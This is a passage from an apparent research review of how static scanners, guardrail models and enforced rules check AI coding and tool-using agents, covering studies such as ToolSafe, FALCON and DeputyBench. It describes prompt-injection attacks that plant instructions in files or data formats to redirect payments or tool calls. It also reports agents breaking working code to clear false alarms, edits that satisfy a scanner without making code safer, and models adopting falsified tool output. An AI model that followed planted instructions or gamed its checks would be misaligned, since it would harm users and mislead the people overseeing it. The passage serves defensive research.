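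Shell commands cause similar difficulty. A program might build the text "convert photo.png photo.jpg" and pass it to the shell, which lets an attacker add a second command inside a file name. The safe version passes the program name and each argument as separate items in a list. This is a small change for a simple command, but the shell also interprets wildcards and connects one command's output to another. The model has to rebuild any such features the program used. No model solved more of these cases than it broke.

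Even the XML result is modest for models other than DeepSeek. Qwen2.5-72B solved only three more cases than it broke, and its 99 cases come from repeated runs of the same tasks. The smaller Qwen model solved none. A fivefold increase in parameters made little difference within the Qwen family, but DeepSeek is also newer and from another developer, so we can't tell from the study which of its qualities mattered.

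Only 11 of the 225 rules interrupted a program. Semgrep's severity rating didn't predict which alerts led to good repairs, and the XML rule and the shell rule both have its highest rating. A builder would do better to choose rules by the kind of repair they require, starting with those where the flagged code has a simple substitute.

### Programs that satisfy the scanner

A team that judges these methods by the number of alerts would overestimate how much they improve security. On RiskyPy, Lunghi and colleagues compared four scanner-guided methods (Comment, Steering and the two versions of FDSP) with the baseline on three models, making 12 comparisons. All 12 showed a significant improvement, of 12.3 to 48.4 percentage points, in the share of programs that worked and triggered no alert. Only two showed a significant improvement when the researchers used the independent security oracle instead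 of alerts. These were Steering and FDSP with Bandit, both on DeepSeek.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. When Qwen2.5-72B used the Semgrep version of FDSP, the share of its programs that worked and triggered no alert rose from 19.2% to 48.9%, while the share that worked and were secure fell from 34.7% to 30.1%.

False alarms explain much of this gap. About half of the flagged working programs on RiskyPy were already secure, so rewriting one to remove the alert improves the scanner's results but not the oracle's. Some repairs also removed the alert but left the program insecure, in 8.6% to 12.1% of the Steering cases on this benchmark. Broken programs can't explain the gap, because both measures exclude them.

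The oracle on RiskyPy is a language model with moderate accuracy, and its errors could hide a small real gain. But they probably don't account for the whole difference, because the combined rate fell in seven of the ten comparisons without a significant gain.

Other studies have found a similar gap. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026) tested 28,984 working programs both with static analysis and by running an exploit, and the two results disagreed for 36.8% of them. Static analysis missed 40% of the programs that the exploit compromised and flagged 27% of those that resisted it. Its alerts were still informative, more so than in Lunghi and colleagues' data. But the two tests' rankings of the methods compared were only moderately similar, and static analysis favoured methods whose code merely contained defensive patterns.

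Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) obtained a more favourable result for a scanner in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*. They had GPT-5.4-mini repair its programs over five rounds, using one of four sources of feedback, and then ran hidden tests of function and security. The first column below shows the improvement measured by the feedback source itself, and the second shows the improvement in the combined rate on the hidden tests, both in percentage points.

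| Feedback source | Reported gain | Gain on hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | +5.0 | +6.7 |
| A language model reading the code | +16.0 | 0.0 |
| Tests written by a model, with expected results | +11.8 | −1.7 |
| FALCON, the authors' own method | +33.3 | +25.2 |

CodeQL's alerts didn't overstate the gain here, perhaps because a superficial change is less likely to clear an alert based on data-flow analysis. The improvement is small, about 8 of 119 tasks, and each source started from a separately generated set of programs. The judging model's assessments were less accurate, showing substantial progress where the hidden tests showed none.

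FALCON tests a program by attacking it instead of reading its code. One model writes scripts that call the new code with hostile inputs, and FALCON runs them in an isolated environment. It then applies fixed checks for signs of harm to the record of each run, and a model judges the unclear cases. The coding model receives each successful attack and the evidence for it. This reduces false alarms, the main weakness of pattern-based alerts, because a working attack is much less likely to be one. However, the result comes from the method's developers, and FALCON requires code that can run safely in isolation.

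### Explanations, repeated repair and extra attempts

*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviews 628 studies of methods for improving the quality of generated code, 124 of which used feedback from a tool. In the reviewed studies, such feedback consistently reduced the problems the tool itself reports. There is less evidence that elaborate ways of presenting the feedback help. In one study using CodeQL, the raw findings helped every model. Explanations from a stronger model helped mainly models already good at following instructions, and didn't consistently beat the raw findings on realistic tasks. In the original FDSP study, having a model put Bandit's report into words added only 1% to 2%.

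These results don't fit well with those of Lunghi and colleagues, where the raw message under Comment did not help DeepSeek but the longer alert under Steering did. The studies used different scanners, models and ways of inserting the message. A builder could reasonably start with the scanner's own output and add a recommended fix only for rules where the model's repairs fail.

Specific advice seems better than vague advice, although the evidence is weak. Firouzi and Ghafari found that when GPT-4o critiqued its own code, 64% of the programs with a specific critique were secure, compared with 56% of those with a general one. They noticed that the model wrote more specific critiques when the code was secure, so the critiques may not have caused the difference.

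Loops that check function as well as security have done better. Kadam describes one by Blyth and colleagues, who marked a few Bandit and Pylint findings in GPT-4o's code each round. (Pylint looks mostly for errors and poor style.) They kept a revision only if it scored no worse on a measure that rejected any program failing its tests. Over ten rounds, the share of programs that Bandit flagged fell from 45.05% to 13.41%, and the share that passed their tests rose from 36.7% to 46.59%. None of the methods that Lunghi and colleagues tested had such a safeguard, which may be one reason those methods broke so many programs. Bandit both guided Blyth's loop and measured its success, so the security gain is probably overstated.

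More rounds don't guarantee more security. In another study that Kadam reviews, GPT-4o repeatedly revised initially secure programs to improve them, and critical vulnerabilities rose by 37.6% after five rounds. Elsewhere, using static analysis to approve each revision increased the rate of hidden security losses from 12.5% to 20.8%, because the scanner had rules for dangerous code but couldn't detect when a revision had removed a protective check.

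Kadam also ran a controlled comparison that included a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5. In the scanner loop, the model received up to three findings per round from Pylint, Bandit and Safety, a tool that checks for vulnerable packages. The software kept a revision only if it passed the tests shown in the task and reduced the findings. In the alternative, best-of-four, the model wrote four separate programs. The software discarded any that failed those tests and chose the remaining program with the least serious findings. Both methods allowed four model calls and used the scanners, but only the loop returned the findings to the model.

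The table shows the strongest and weakest of the four models. CWEval and BaxBench measure the combined rate with tests and attacks. The last measure is the share of programs in which an analyser found a security problem, so lower is better.

| Model and measure | One attempt | Best-of-four | Scanner loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, CWEval | 74.9% | 78.2% | 79.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, BaxBench | 58.5% | 60.5% | 61.5% |
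| Claude Opus 5.5, programs with an alert | 42.7% | 31.2% | 13.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b, CWEval | 45.0% | 48.1% | 53.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b, BaxBench | 26.4% | 34.0% | 30.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, programs with an alert | 44.9% | 37.8% | 16.1% |

The loop cut the share of programs with an alert by about two thirds, but its effect on actual security was much smaller. Compared with one attempt, the combined rate rose for all four models on both benchmarks, by 3.0 to 8.1 points. Only two of the eight increases exceeded the margin of error, both on BaxBench with versions of Google's Gemma 4. None of the eight differences between the loop and best-of-four exceeded the margin of error, so returning the findings to the model had no measurable security benefit over using them to choose among independent attempts.

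The small, steady gains over one attempt are still more encouraging than the losses Lunghi and colleagues saw on BaxBench. The requirement to pass visible tests may have prevented the worst repairs, although the models and scanner rules also differed. Even with these tests, the loop lowered the share of correct programs by 5 to 10 percentage points for three of the four models on HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems. It caused no measurable loss on contest problems published after the models' training, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

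Kadam then tested 29 published security methods, including several without a scanner, on one of the Gemma models. Compared with best-of-n sampling, 23 reduced the alerts from a rule-based detector, but only 6 had a higher combined rate on CWEval. Many of these differences are within the margin of error. Kadam was the study's only author and matched the number of model calls across methods but not the number of tokens, so the exact rankings deserve less weight than the repeated finding that reducing alerts often doesn't improve security.

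### Full coding agents

Lunghi and colleagues tested models that wrote a single piece of code without an agent's tools, and they caution that agents may respond differently to alerts. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) notes that many studies of code security share this limitation, even though developers increasingly use agents. An agent can read the surrounding project, run the program and see any errors. It might then undo a bad repair that stops the application from starting, or reuse a safe function from elsewhere in the project.

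Agents don't reliably use these advantages. In *A.S.E 2.0*, coding agents came across the relevant safeguard in the existing code in only 27% to 36% of runs, because most of their searches were about what the program should do. Runs in which they saw it were more often secure. An alert that pointed to the project's own safeguard might therefore help more than a general warning, but the study didn't test such an alert.

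The security of agent-written code has plenty of room for improvement. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes SecureVibeBench, a set of 105 C and C++ tasks based on real vulnerabilities. Across five agents and five models, the best pairing produced a correct and secure solution only 23.8% of the time. Newer models have the same problem. On SusVibes, a benchmark of changes to real Python projects, Kadam found that leading models' pass rates were 38 to 44 percentage points lower on security tests than on functional tests.

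Le and colleagues used SusVibes to test FALCON inside three full coding agents: SWE-agent, Claude Code and OpenCode. Before accepting a change, FALCON attacked the modified code and sent any successful attack back to the agent, for up to five rounds. The table shows the share of tasks that passed the security tests, averaged over the three agents.

| Model | Without FALCON | With FALCON |
|---|---|---|
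| GPT-5.4-mini | 12.4% | 17.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.3% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 19.0% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20.8% | 24.9% |

The share that passed the functional tests also rose for every model, by 0.7 to 2.5 points. This is good evidence that an enforced check can help a full agent without breaking its code. The security gains of 3 to 5 points are far smaller than the 25 points FALCON achieved on short programs, and about three quarters of the tasks still failed the security tests. The baseline agents received no such feedback, so the additional rounds may account for some of the improvement. The result also provides little evidence about static analysers, because FALCON reports attacks it has carried out.

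The closest test of a static analyser with full agents measured only whether the software worked, so the effect on security is unknown. Kadam gave thirteen models tasks from DeepSWE, a set of programming jobs in complete code projects, and returned scanner findings between runs of the agent. With four runs and this feedback, 11 of the 13 models completed fewer tasks than in a single run. Most of the differences were small enough to be chance, but Claude Opus 5.5's completion rate fell from 75.2% to 66.2%, which was outside the margin of error. The agents may have damaged working code while clearing alerts, as the Qwen models did, but the results don't identify the cause.

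A static analyser may also find little to report in a current agent's code. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) had Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 build the same web application in 12 sessions. Bandit, Semgrep and two tools that check for vulnerable packages found no problems in any of the 12 versions. The researchers then ran 33 tests on each version, some for protections the prompts had requested and some for protections they hadn't mentioned. No version limited repeated login attempts. Claude Code's upload page accepted executable files in two of its three Next.js sessions, although the prompt allowed only two data formats.

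The sample is small, and nobody had asked for some of the missing protections. But the upload error broke an explicit instruction, and pattern-based rules tend to miss this kind of flaw. These scanners would have found no problems in any of the 12 sessions, so an agent using them to check its own work would have had no reason to look at the upload page again.

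## Checking actions before they run

Insecure code does no harm until someone runs it, so there is usually time to scan it again or repair it. An agent may be unable to undo sending a message, paying a bill or deleting a folder, so the check has to come after the agent proposes the action and before the software carries it out. The check also needs more context than a code scan. Passing a visitor's text to `eval` is risky in almost any program, but a $500 transfer may be routine or fraudulent depending on who asked for it and what the agent has just read.

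### A guardrail model that judges each step

In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained a guardrail model called TS-Guard to check an agent's tool calls before they run. TS-Guard judges one proposed call at a time, whereas many earlier guardrails for agents judged a complete plan or a finished session. It receives the user's request, the agent's earlier actions and their results, the proposed call and, where available, descriptions of the tools.

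TS-Guard writes a brief analysis and then gives three judgements: whether the user's request is harmful, whether the proposed action is linked to an attack in the material the agent has read, and whether the action is safe, unsafe or somewhere in between. In training, the model received a third of the full reward for each correct judgement, so it lost reward if it called an action unsafe but failed to connect it to the attack.

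A companion method, TS-Flow, passes TS-Guard's output to the agent. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the electricity bill in a file where someone has planted an instruction to send $900 to another account.

1. The agent reads the file and proposes the $900 transfer.
2. The software holds the transfer and sends TS-Guard the request, the history and the proposed call.
3. TS-Guard reports that the user's request is harmless, but that the transfer follows planted text and is unsafe.
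4. The software appends this report to the agent's context and makes no transfer.
5. The agent reasons again with the report in view and, if all goes well, pays the bill.

LlamaFirewall, an open-source guardrail system, ends the run when it detects an attack. That protects the money but leaves the bill unpaid.

### Returning feedback or stopping the run

Mou and colleagues compared the two responses on agents built from GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-14B. They used AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench (ASB), which give an agent harmless tasks while an attacker tries to make it do something else. ASB puts direct attacks in the prompt and indirect attacks in the results of tool calls. Both arrangements below used TS-Guard as the detector.

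| Agent and test | Successful attacks: no guard | Stop the run | Return feedback | Harmless tasks completed: no guard | Stop the run | Return feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 56.2% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 26.9% | 20.8% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o, ASB direct | 82.3% | 5.5% | 6.8% | 12.5% | 2.8% | 18.9% |
| GPT-4o, ASB indirect | 80.0% | 5.5% | 6.2% | 48.0% | 46.6% | 49.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, AgentDojo | 17.6% | 1.1% | 1.8% | 42.6% | 36.5% | 42.7% |
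| Qwen2.5-14B, ASB direct | 95.3% | 5.8% | 7.3% | 18.8% | 4.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ASB indirect | 86.5% | 6.5% | 7.0% | 52.3% | 50.0% | 58.1% |

Returning feedback to the agent let through up to 1.5 percentage points more attacks than stopping it, but the agent completed 2 to 26 points more of the harmless tasks. In all six rows, it completed at least as many harmless tasks as it did with no guard, probably because a successful attack distracts the agent from the user's task and the feedback brings it back.

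According to the paper's abstract, harmful calls fell by 65% overall and completed harmless tasks rose by about 10%. On average across the six rows, the attack success rate fell by about 65 percentage points and the task completion rate rose by about 7.

The comparison is imperfect because the LlamaFirewall version also ran a separate filter on the agent's inputs, which could have stopped some runs by itself. The ASB results may also overstate TS-Guard's performance, because its training data included sessions from three of ASB's subject areas, although the test used the other seven. The AgentDojo rows are the better guide to performance elsewhere. Both agent models are old, and the attacks came from the benchmarks, so none were written to fool TS-Guard.

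Much of the benefit came from the explanation. On ASB's indirect attacks, the Qwen agent fell for 26.0% when it received only the safety rating and 7.0% when it received the full report. With the rating alone, it completed about as many harmless tasks as it did with no guard (52.5% against 52.3%). An agent that sees only a rating can tell that it should avoid an action, but it gets little help in working out what the user wanted. The full report also helped more than the rating on AgentHarm, a set of harmful requests that an agent should refuse. The Qwen agent refused 42.0% of them unaided, 79.5% with the rating and 95.5% with the full report.

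A scanner with many false alarms can keep an agent from completing harmless tasks, even if its feedback is good. Mou and colleagues also connected the Qwen agent to ShieldAgent, another guardrail model. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell to 0.9%, but the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 42.6% to 26.4%. ShieldAgent's published scores on recorded AgentDojo sessions imply that it flagged about 54% of the safe actions. GPT-4o, used as a guardrail on the same records, caught every unsafe action but flagged about 62% of the safe ones.

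TS-Guard did much better, catching 89% of the unsafe actions and flagging about 7% of the safe ones. But if only 1% of an agent's actions were unsafe, about 11% of TS-Guard's alerts would be correct, and an agent that trusted them too readily would abandon a lot of legitimate work. Mou and colleagues note that agents also sometimes fail to take the feedback into account, and TS-Flow has no other way to make them act on it.

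### A way out without a warning

Some of the benefit of a check might come from giving the model a safe option, as the tool labelled safe did in the Zenity Labs test described earlier. Zenity made over 7,000 calls to what it counts as 11 models, although its list names nine distinct ones, some reached through two interfaces. The attacks put a harmful instruction inside a data format such as JSON. A model tends to complete such a structure, and in doing so it may fill in a malicious database command or follow the attacker's list of steps.

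| Setting | Reduction in risk | Harmless cases that ended in the safe tool |
|---|---|---|
| The attack makes the model write dangerous text into a tool call | Up to 70% | Not stated |
| The model reads an attacker's workflow, and the safe tool is its only tool | About 70% on average | 0% |
| The model can choose among several tools | Over 95% | About 20% |

The prevention rates given earlier (80.0% with no added tool, 81.3% with a neutral one and 98.7% with the safe one) come from a separate experiment. Zenity doesn't say which models it used or how many trials it ran. The percentages would fit 60, 61 and 74 successes out of 75, in which case the neutral tool added only one success. The label had a much larger effect, cutting the failure rate from about 19% to about 1%.

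The safe tool gave no information about the threat, so Zenity examined one small model, Llama-3-8B, to find out why the tool had an effect. The neutral tool and the safe tool changed the model's internal activity by almost the same amount, even though they led to different behaviour. Zenity concluded that the label matters when the model selects an action but has little effect on how the model represents the attack. This is a plausible reading of one model, and Zenity describes the mechanism as incomplete.

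The 20% rate of unnecessary exits is a serious drawback. If 10 tasks in 1,000 carried an attack, an agent in the several-tools setting would abandon about 198 harmless tasks to avoid at most 10 attacks. A vendor also ran this test, without adaptive attackers, and the benefit ranged from none to complete prevention depending on the model. None of the 800 ordinary prompt injections that Zenity tried on four leading models succeeded, so they could not show whether the safe tool helps.

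By contrast, *DeputyBench* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) reports a small experiment in which removing a tool for reporting security concerns had no visible effect. The tool was part of an early version of the benchmark, which places an agent in a simulated company and gives it pairs of similar requests, one that company records permit and one that they forbid.

| Model | Forbidden requests stopped, of 27: with the tool | Without it, in three repetitions | Permitted requests left undone, of 27: with the tool | Without it, in three repetitions |
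|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6.1 Sol | 27 | 27, 27, 27 | 9 | 9, 11, 11 |
| Gemini 4 | 27 | 27, 27, 27 | 4 | 2, 2, 3 |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 19 | 17, 20, 20 | 2 | 1, 2, 1 |

Zhao and Lin call the design confounded. They compared three repetitions without the tool with one earlier repetition with it, and they changed the instructions for the model that judged the results, because the old instructions referred to the tool. Either difference could have hidden an effect or produced one. Two of the three models also stopped every forbidden request with and without the tool, so only Seed 2.1 Pro had room to improve.

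The two results may be compatible. A DeputyBench agent can always decline by writing a reply to the user, so a reporting tool adds little. Zenity's attacks push the model to complete a structure, and a safe tool lets it do that without causing harm. If this is right, such a tool helps most where the software requires a tool call at every step, as in an automated workflow with no user to reply to.

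### Fixed rules at the point of action

A guardrail model has to infer whether an action is acceptable. Ordinary code can check some actions in a few lines, because whether they are acceptable depends only on a written rule and the contents of a database. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested enforced checks of this kind on the airline tasks in τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers.

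The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request. An agent can cancel a ticket against the airline's policy, and the tool will report success. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, 78% of failures left the database in the wrong state without any error message, so neither the agent nor anyone reading the transcript would have had an obvious reason to look again.

Reddy and colleagues wrote four checks that each read the proposed call and the current database, then either allow the call or reject it. If a check rejects the call, the agent receives the reason in place of the tool's result. The checks use no language model and change nothing themselves. Across 50 tasks with five runs each, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% with the checks. A repeat with 15 new runs per task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, as the share of tasks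 that succeeded in all five original runs rose from 8% to 26%.

Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks in which a check rejected something. The success rate on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which is within the margin of error. This supports the view that the checks caused the gain.

The researchers then compared each rejected call with the correct solution to the task.

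| Rule | Calls rejected | Correctly rejected | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel only eligible reservations | 161 | 161 | 100% |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 | 78% |
| Charge correctly for baggage | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| Never change the number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 100% |

The cancellation rule produced nearly all of the benefit. When the researchers dropped one rule at a time from a slightly larger set, only dropping the cancellation rule lowered the success rate. The baggage rule was wrong 95% of the time, so someone still has to check that fixed rules give the right answer, even though they give the same answer every time.

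In one task, a rule helped in a way that better reasoning can't. The customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents without the check solved this task at most once in 16 attempts, while agents with it succeeded all 16 times because the check used the booking record instead of the customer's claims. In another task, the check prevented a forbidden change, but the agent failed all five runs because it kept having its action rejected and never found a permitted alternative.

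A stronger model, GPT-5.2, also proposed forbidden changes, and the checks raised its success rate from 61.2% to 71.6%. With the margin of error, that gain could be as small as 0.4 percentage points or as large as 20.8, and nobody has repeated the test. Results on three tasks got worse after a check rejected something.

The checks didn't help on eight retail tasks where the tools already enforced the rules. Success fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, which could be chance, although a mistake in one check had blocked some corrected requests. Reddy and colleagues wrote and tested their rules on the same 50 airline tasks, and they didn't try stating the rules more forcefully in the prompt. A stronger prompt might prevent some of the ordinary violations, though it would help less against a customer who lies about the facts.

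Coding agents have used enforced checks for longer. SWE-agent, released in 2024, checked a file's syntax after every edit and automatically reversed any edit that failed, so the agent could try again. In the comparison usually cited, this reportedly raised the share of tasks solved from 15.0% to 18.0%. The check was for broken code, not threats, and it could run just after the action because an edit is easy to undo.

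Someone also has to decide what happens when a check can't reach a verdict. Reddy and colleagues' software allows the call if a check crashes, which keeps the agent working but leaves that action unprotected. Missing records cause a similar problem. In DeputyBench tests with six models, agents carried out a restricted action in 3.5% of runs when the records forbade it and in 10.3% when someone had removed the deciding record. Four privacy tasks accounted for 61 of the 100 such actions. One of these tasks limited the total number of people whose data the company could send abroad. Agents exported more data in 26 of its 36 runs, although the records no longer showed the total. A rule blocking any export when the total is missing would have prevented all 26.

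### Optional and enforced checks

TS-Flow and the airline rules are enforced checks. The value of an optional check also depends on how often the agent calls the scanner before dangerous actions and how often before harmless ones.

The earlier net-benefit formula shows how much this matters. The example values are the same as before, the loss is 1,000 per threat, and the call rates below are hypothetical.

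| When the scanner runs | Dangerous actions scanned | Harmless actions scanned | Net benefit per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced on every action | 100% | 100% | +4.1 |
| Optional, and the agent chooses well | 90% | 10% | +5.0 |
| Optional, and the agent chooses at random | 50% | 50% | +2.0 |
| Optional, and the agent overlooks most threats | 10% | 50% | −0.3 |

An optional check can do better than an enforced one if the agent judges risk well, because it avoids most false alarms. But the scanner exists because that judgement sometimes fails. An optional check works worst against prompt injection, because an agent that has accepted a planted instruction treats the resulting action as part of its job and has no particular reason to scan it.

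DeputyBench offers some indirect evidence on whether agents check without prompting. In one experiment, six models worked on 29 tasks. Half of the requests named the checks the agent should make, and the other half left the agent to think of them. Naming the checks raised the share of forbidden requests handled safely by 0.3 percentage points on tasks that needed one lookup and by 2.3 points on tasks that required combining several facts. Neither difference exceeded the margin of error, and four of the six models were already close to perfect.

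In 24 of the 39 harmful runs without a reminder to check, the agent showed no sign of checking. In 21 of the 30 harmful runs with a reminder, the agent had the deciding evidence available and acted anyway. Language models assigned these labels and agreed with each other only about 70% of the time, so the counts are rough. They suggest that telling an agent to check can replace one kind of failure with another. The agents were looking up company records, and an explicit warning from a scanner might be harder to disregard than those records.

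In the airline tests, the rule about reading a record before changing it rejected 90 calls, so agents repeatedly tried to change records they hadn't looked at. A lookup takes very little effort and directly helps with the task, so agents may be even more likely to skip a security scan that seems unrelated to it. A builder who prefers an optional check can measure how often the agent uses it by giving the agent known dangerous actions and counting how often it calls the scanner first.

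The software can reduce the delays and false alarms of enforced checks by scanning only certain types of tool calls. For example, it could let the agent read a calendar without a scan, but scan an invitation before it goes to an outside address. The agent still doesn't decide which calls are scanned.

### Agents that build their own checks

Fixed rules cover only the dangers that someone has thought of. In *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had language models write new checks as new risks appeared. Their system, EVOLVE, assigns this work to defence agents separate from the agent they protect.

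One defence agent examines the request and the planned actions, names the risk and decides whether checking for it requires a tool. If so, it writes a short Python program to test for that risk. A second agent searches a library for a similar tool and merges the two if it finds one. A third runs the tool in an isolated container, along with the planned actions. An auditor then reads the tool's code and the record of the run, and looks for ten common types of software weakness. If it finds any, it repairs the tool, for up to three rounds. Tools that still fail are discarded, and the rest join the library.

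The audit was necessary because over 20% of the tools written by DeepSeek and GPT-4o contained a weakness beforehand, rising to 50% for GPT-4o's household device tools. Auditing reduced the share from 44.8% to 8.2% for DeepSeek's programming tools, and from 15.9% to 1.9% for GPT-4o's finance tools. A language model also judged which tools had weaknesses, so these figures would exclude any flaw that both the auditor and the judge overlooked.

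The admission audit mainly checks whether a tool's code is secure, so a tool can pass and still be bad at recognising danger. Yang and colleagues tested recognition by asking GPT-4o to classify 252 records of agent behaviour, with and without a finished library. The library raised accuracy from 62.7% to 78.2% and increased the average number of model calls per record from 1 to 3.2.

The published percentages imply that GPT-4o wrongly flagged 91 of the 97 safe records without the tools and 53, still more than half, with them. It caught nearly all the unsafe records either way, so the tools made its alerts more informative. The gain could be smaller on new cases because EVOLVE had built the library from the same 252 records.

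The full version of EVOLVE scored higher than four other defences on all 12 combinations of benchmark and model. The tests involved classifying records as safe or unsafe, so the results don't establish that a working agent would complete more tasks. Only a few demonstrations used live systems. In one, EVOLVE refused a transfer to an unknown account, while the unprotected agent simulated it. In another, a robot arm had to move a knife along a blocked path, and EVOLVE revised the plan so that the arm cleared the obstacle first.

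For now, a builder could use such a system to propose checks and then test each one on ordinary harmless actions before enforcing it. Testing matters because even a rule that people write from a clear policy can fail, as Reddy and colleagues' baggage rule did in 40 of 42 cases.

### Matching the trigger to the action

The right trigger for a check depends mostly on whether someone can undo the action and whether the software can access the facts needed to judge it. The table shows how the evidence above applies to common cases, though no study has compared all of these arrangements.

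| Kind of action | Trigger | Response to an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Searching or reading private files | None for the read itself; enforced scan of any outside text it returns | Report the planted text to the agent |
| Editing a file in a project with saved versions | Enforced quick check just after the edit | Undo the edit and return the error |
| Cancelling, refunding or approving under a written policy | Enforced rule that reads the database, unless the tool already applies the policy | Block the call and give the reason |
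| Sending a message or paying someone after reading outside text | Enforced guardrail model that receives the full history | Hold the action and return a full explanation |
| Deleting data or running a command that nobody can reverse | Enforced rule, followed by a guardrail model for cases the rule can't decide | Block by default, and ask a person if the facts are missing |
| Unusual work that no rule covers | Optional check, in addition to any enforced ones | Inform the agent and let it decide |

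Many actions fit more than one row. A refund may comply with the airline's policy and still be the result of a planted instruction, so it needs both a rule and a guardrail model. The rule should run first because it is faster and uses almost no compute, and the guardrail model then has fewer cases to judge.

Builders can easily add an exit option to an automated workflow that otherwise forces the agent to call a tool. They should count how often harmless tasks end in an exit, since a rate near Zenity's 20% would be unacceptable for most routine work. Optional checks are best kept for cases where skipping the check does little damage, such as an agent asking for a second opinion on an unfamiliar package before installing it in a disposable test environment.

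## How agents respond to what a scanner reports

A scanner helps only if the agent acts on its alerts, but an agent that acts on every alert changes work that was fine as well as repairing what it can. In the earlier example with a loss of 1,000 per threat, the net benefit falls from +4.1 when one in four false alarms leads to damage to about +0.4 when all of them do.

### Four cases

A scan returns either an alert or an all-clear, and either can be wrong.

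| Scan result | Actual state | What a good agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Dangerous (true alert) | Removes the threat, confirms that the result still does what the user asked, and scans again. If it can't do both, it stops and tells the user. |
| Alert | Harmless (false alarm) | Keeps the work, records why the alert doesn't apply, and continues. |
| All-clear | Harmless (true all-clear) | Continues. |
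| All-clear | Dangerous (false all-clear) | Keeps any doubts it already had and runs the checks it would have run without a scanner. |

The agent knows the scan result but not whether its output is actually safe. To tell a true alert from a false alarm, it needs other evidence, such as the task description, the surrounding code or a test. An all-clear gives it nothing to investigate, so the safest policy is to assume the result covers only the dangers the scanner has rules for.

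Lunghi and colleagues point out that developers use reviews and testing to make up for what a scanner misses. If an agent revises its work only in response to alerts, those problems remain.

### A false alarm that broke working servers

The clearest evidence on false alarms comes from BaxBench, where Semgrep flags a network setting that the tasks require. BaxBench runs each application in a container, an isolated environment with its own network address, so the server has to listen on 0.0.0.0 for the tests and attacks to reach it from outside. Semgrep's rule makes sense elsewhere, because a developer who uses this setting on a laptop might expose the application to everyone on the same network.

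Lunghi and colleagues examined how models responded to this alert under Steering, whose prompt told them to put the task ahead of the recommended fix. In 83 cases, the rule raised an alert and the model's unaided version of the application had worked. The models removed the required setting in 79 of these cases, and two of the three models never kept it. The researchers call this overcompliance.

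The models typically replaced the setting with a loopback address, which accepts connections only from the same machine. The published outcome counts imply that 38 of the 79 applications were insecure before the change and that all 38 stopped working after it. The other 41 had already withstood every attack and needed no repair, but many of them probably stopped working too.

The scanner's results would have hidden the damage. The share of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's applications that Semgrep flagged fell from 34.1% to 3.6%, but the share that worked and triggered no alert rose only from 43.3% to 44.8%. Nearly all of the drop in alerts came from applications that no longer worked. A simple test by the agent could also miss the problem, because the server responds normally to connections from the same machine and fails only when someone tries to reach it from outside.

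The model's response seems to depend on how it receives the alert. Under Comment, which includes no recommended fix, 68.3% of DeepSeek's applications worked, slightly more than the 65.9% that worked without a scanner. Semgrep still flagged 35.3% of them, so DeepSeek had probably kept the setting in most cases. The recommended fix under Steering, or its position in the prompt, may therefore have made the model more likely to follow the alert. The repeated deletions may also contribute, since the model can keep the setting only by writing it again each time.

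Models don't always remove what a scanner flags. Another Semgrep rule flags requests to web addresses that a program computes while running, which many RiskyPy tasks call for. DeepSeek kept the flagged behaviour in 53.4% of the 73 cases where this rule interrupted it. Removing the request would often defeat the program's purpose, whereas changing a network address is a small edit, which may explain the difference between the two rules. But keeping the request doesn't show that the model weighed the alert against the task, because it may have found no alternative before the scanner switched off. Fetching an address that a user supplies can also be a real weakness, so keeping the request may sometimes have been wrong.

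Human developers tend to make the opposite mistake and ignore warnings when false alarms are frequent, according to earlier research cited by Lunghi and colleagues. This leaves real flaws in place but doesn't break working code. A set of rules that merely annoys developers could therefore do much more harm when an agent receives the alerts.

### False results from other tools

There is more evidence on how agents treat false results from tools in general. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models with three tools whose results the researchers had altered. (This is a different team from the developers of EVOLVE.)

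- **Web search.** Agents answered 418 factual questions. Another model rewrote the search results to support a wrong answer, such as naming a former German chancellor as the current one.
- **Sub-agent.** Agents requested summaries of 45 papers and novels from a second language model. The researchers replaced one main claim in each summary with a false one.
- **Code executor.** Agents solved 300 arithmetic problems by running code. The software changed every number in the output by a factor of up to 2, and also reversed the sign in half the problems.

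The researchers measured how often an agent carried the false content into its final answer (the adoption rate). They also measured this rate on only the items that the same model had answered correctly without the tool (the override rate). The last column shows the results of other alterations.

| Tool | Adoption rate | Override rate | Adoption rate with other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% | 12.6% for the answer to an unrelated question; 36.9% for an invented name or absurd number |
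| Sub-agent | 40.1% | 26.8% | 27.3% for a false claim added to a correct summary |
| Code executor | 35.5% | 33.5% | 24.5% for numbers wrong by a factor of 2 to 101 |

Adopting a false search result can be reasonable, since people use search to find what they don't know. The override rate is more troubling because the model had shown it could find the right answer. Four OpenAI models solved 85% to 94% of the arithmetic problems unaided, but gave the tool's false answer on 49% to 60% of those they could solve. Other models did much better, with arithmetic override rates of 4.7% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B and 7.1% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

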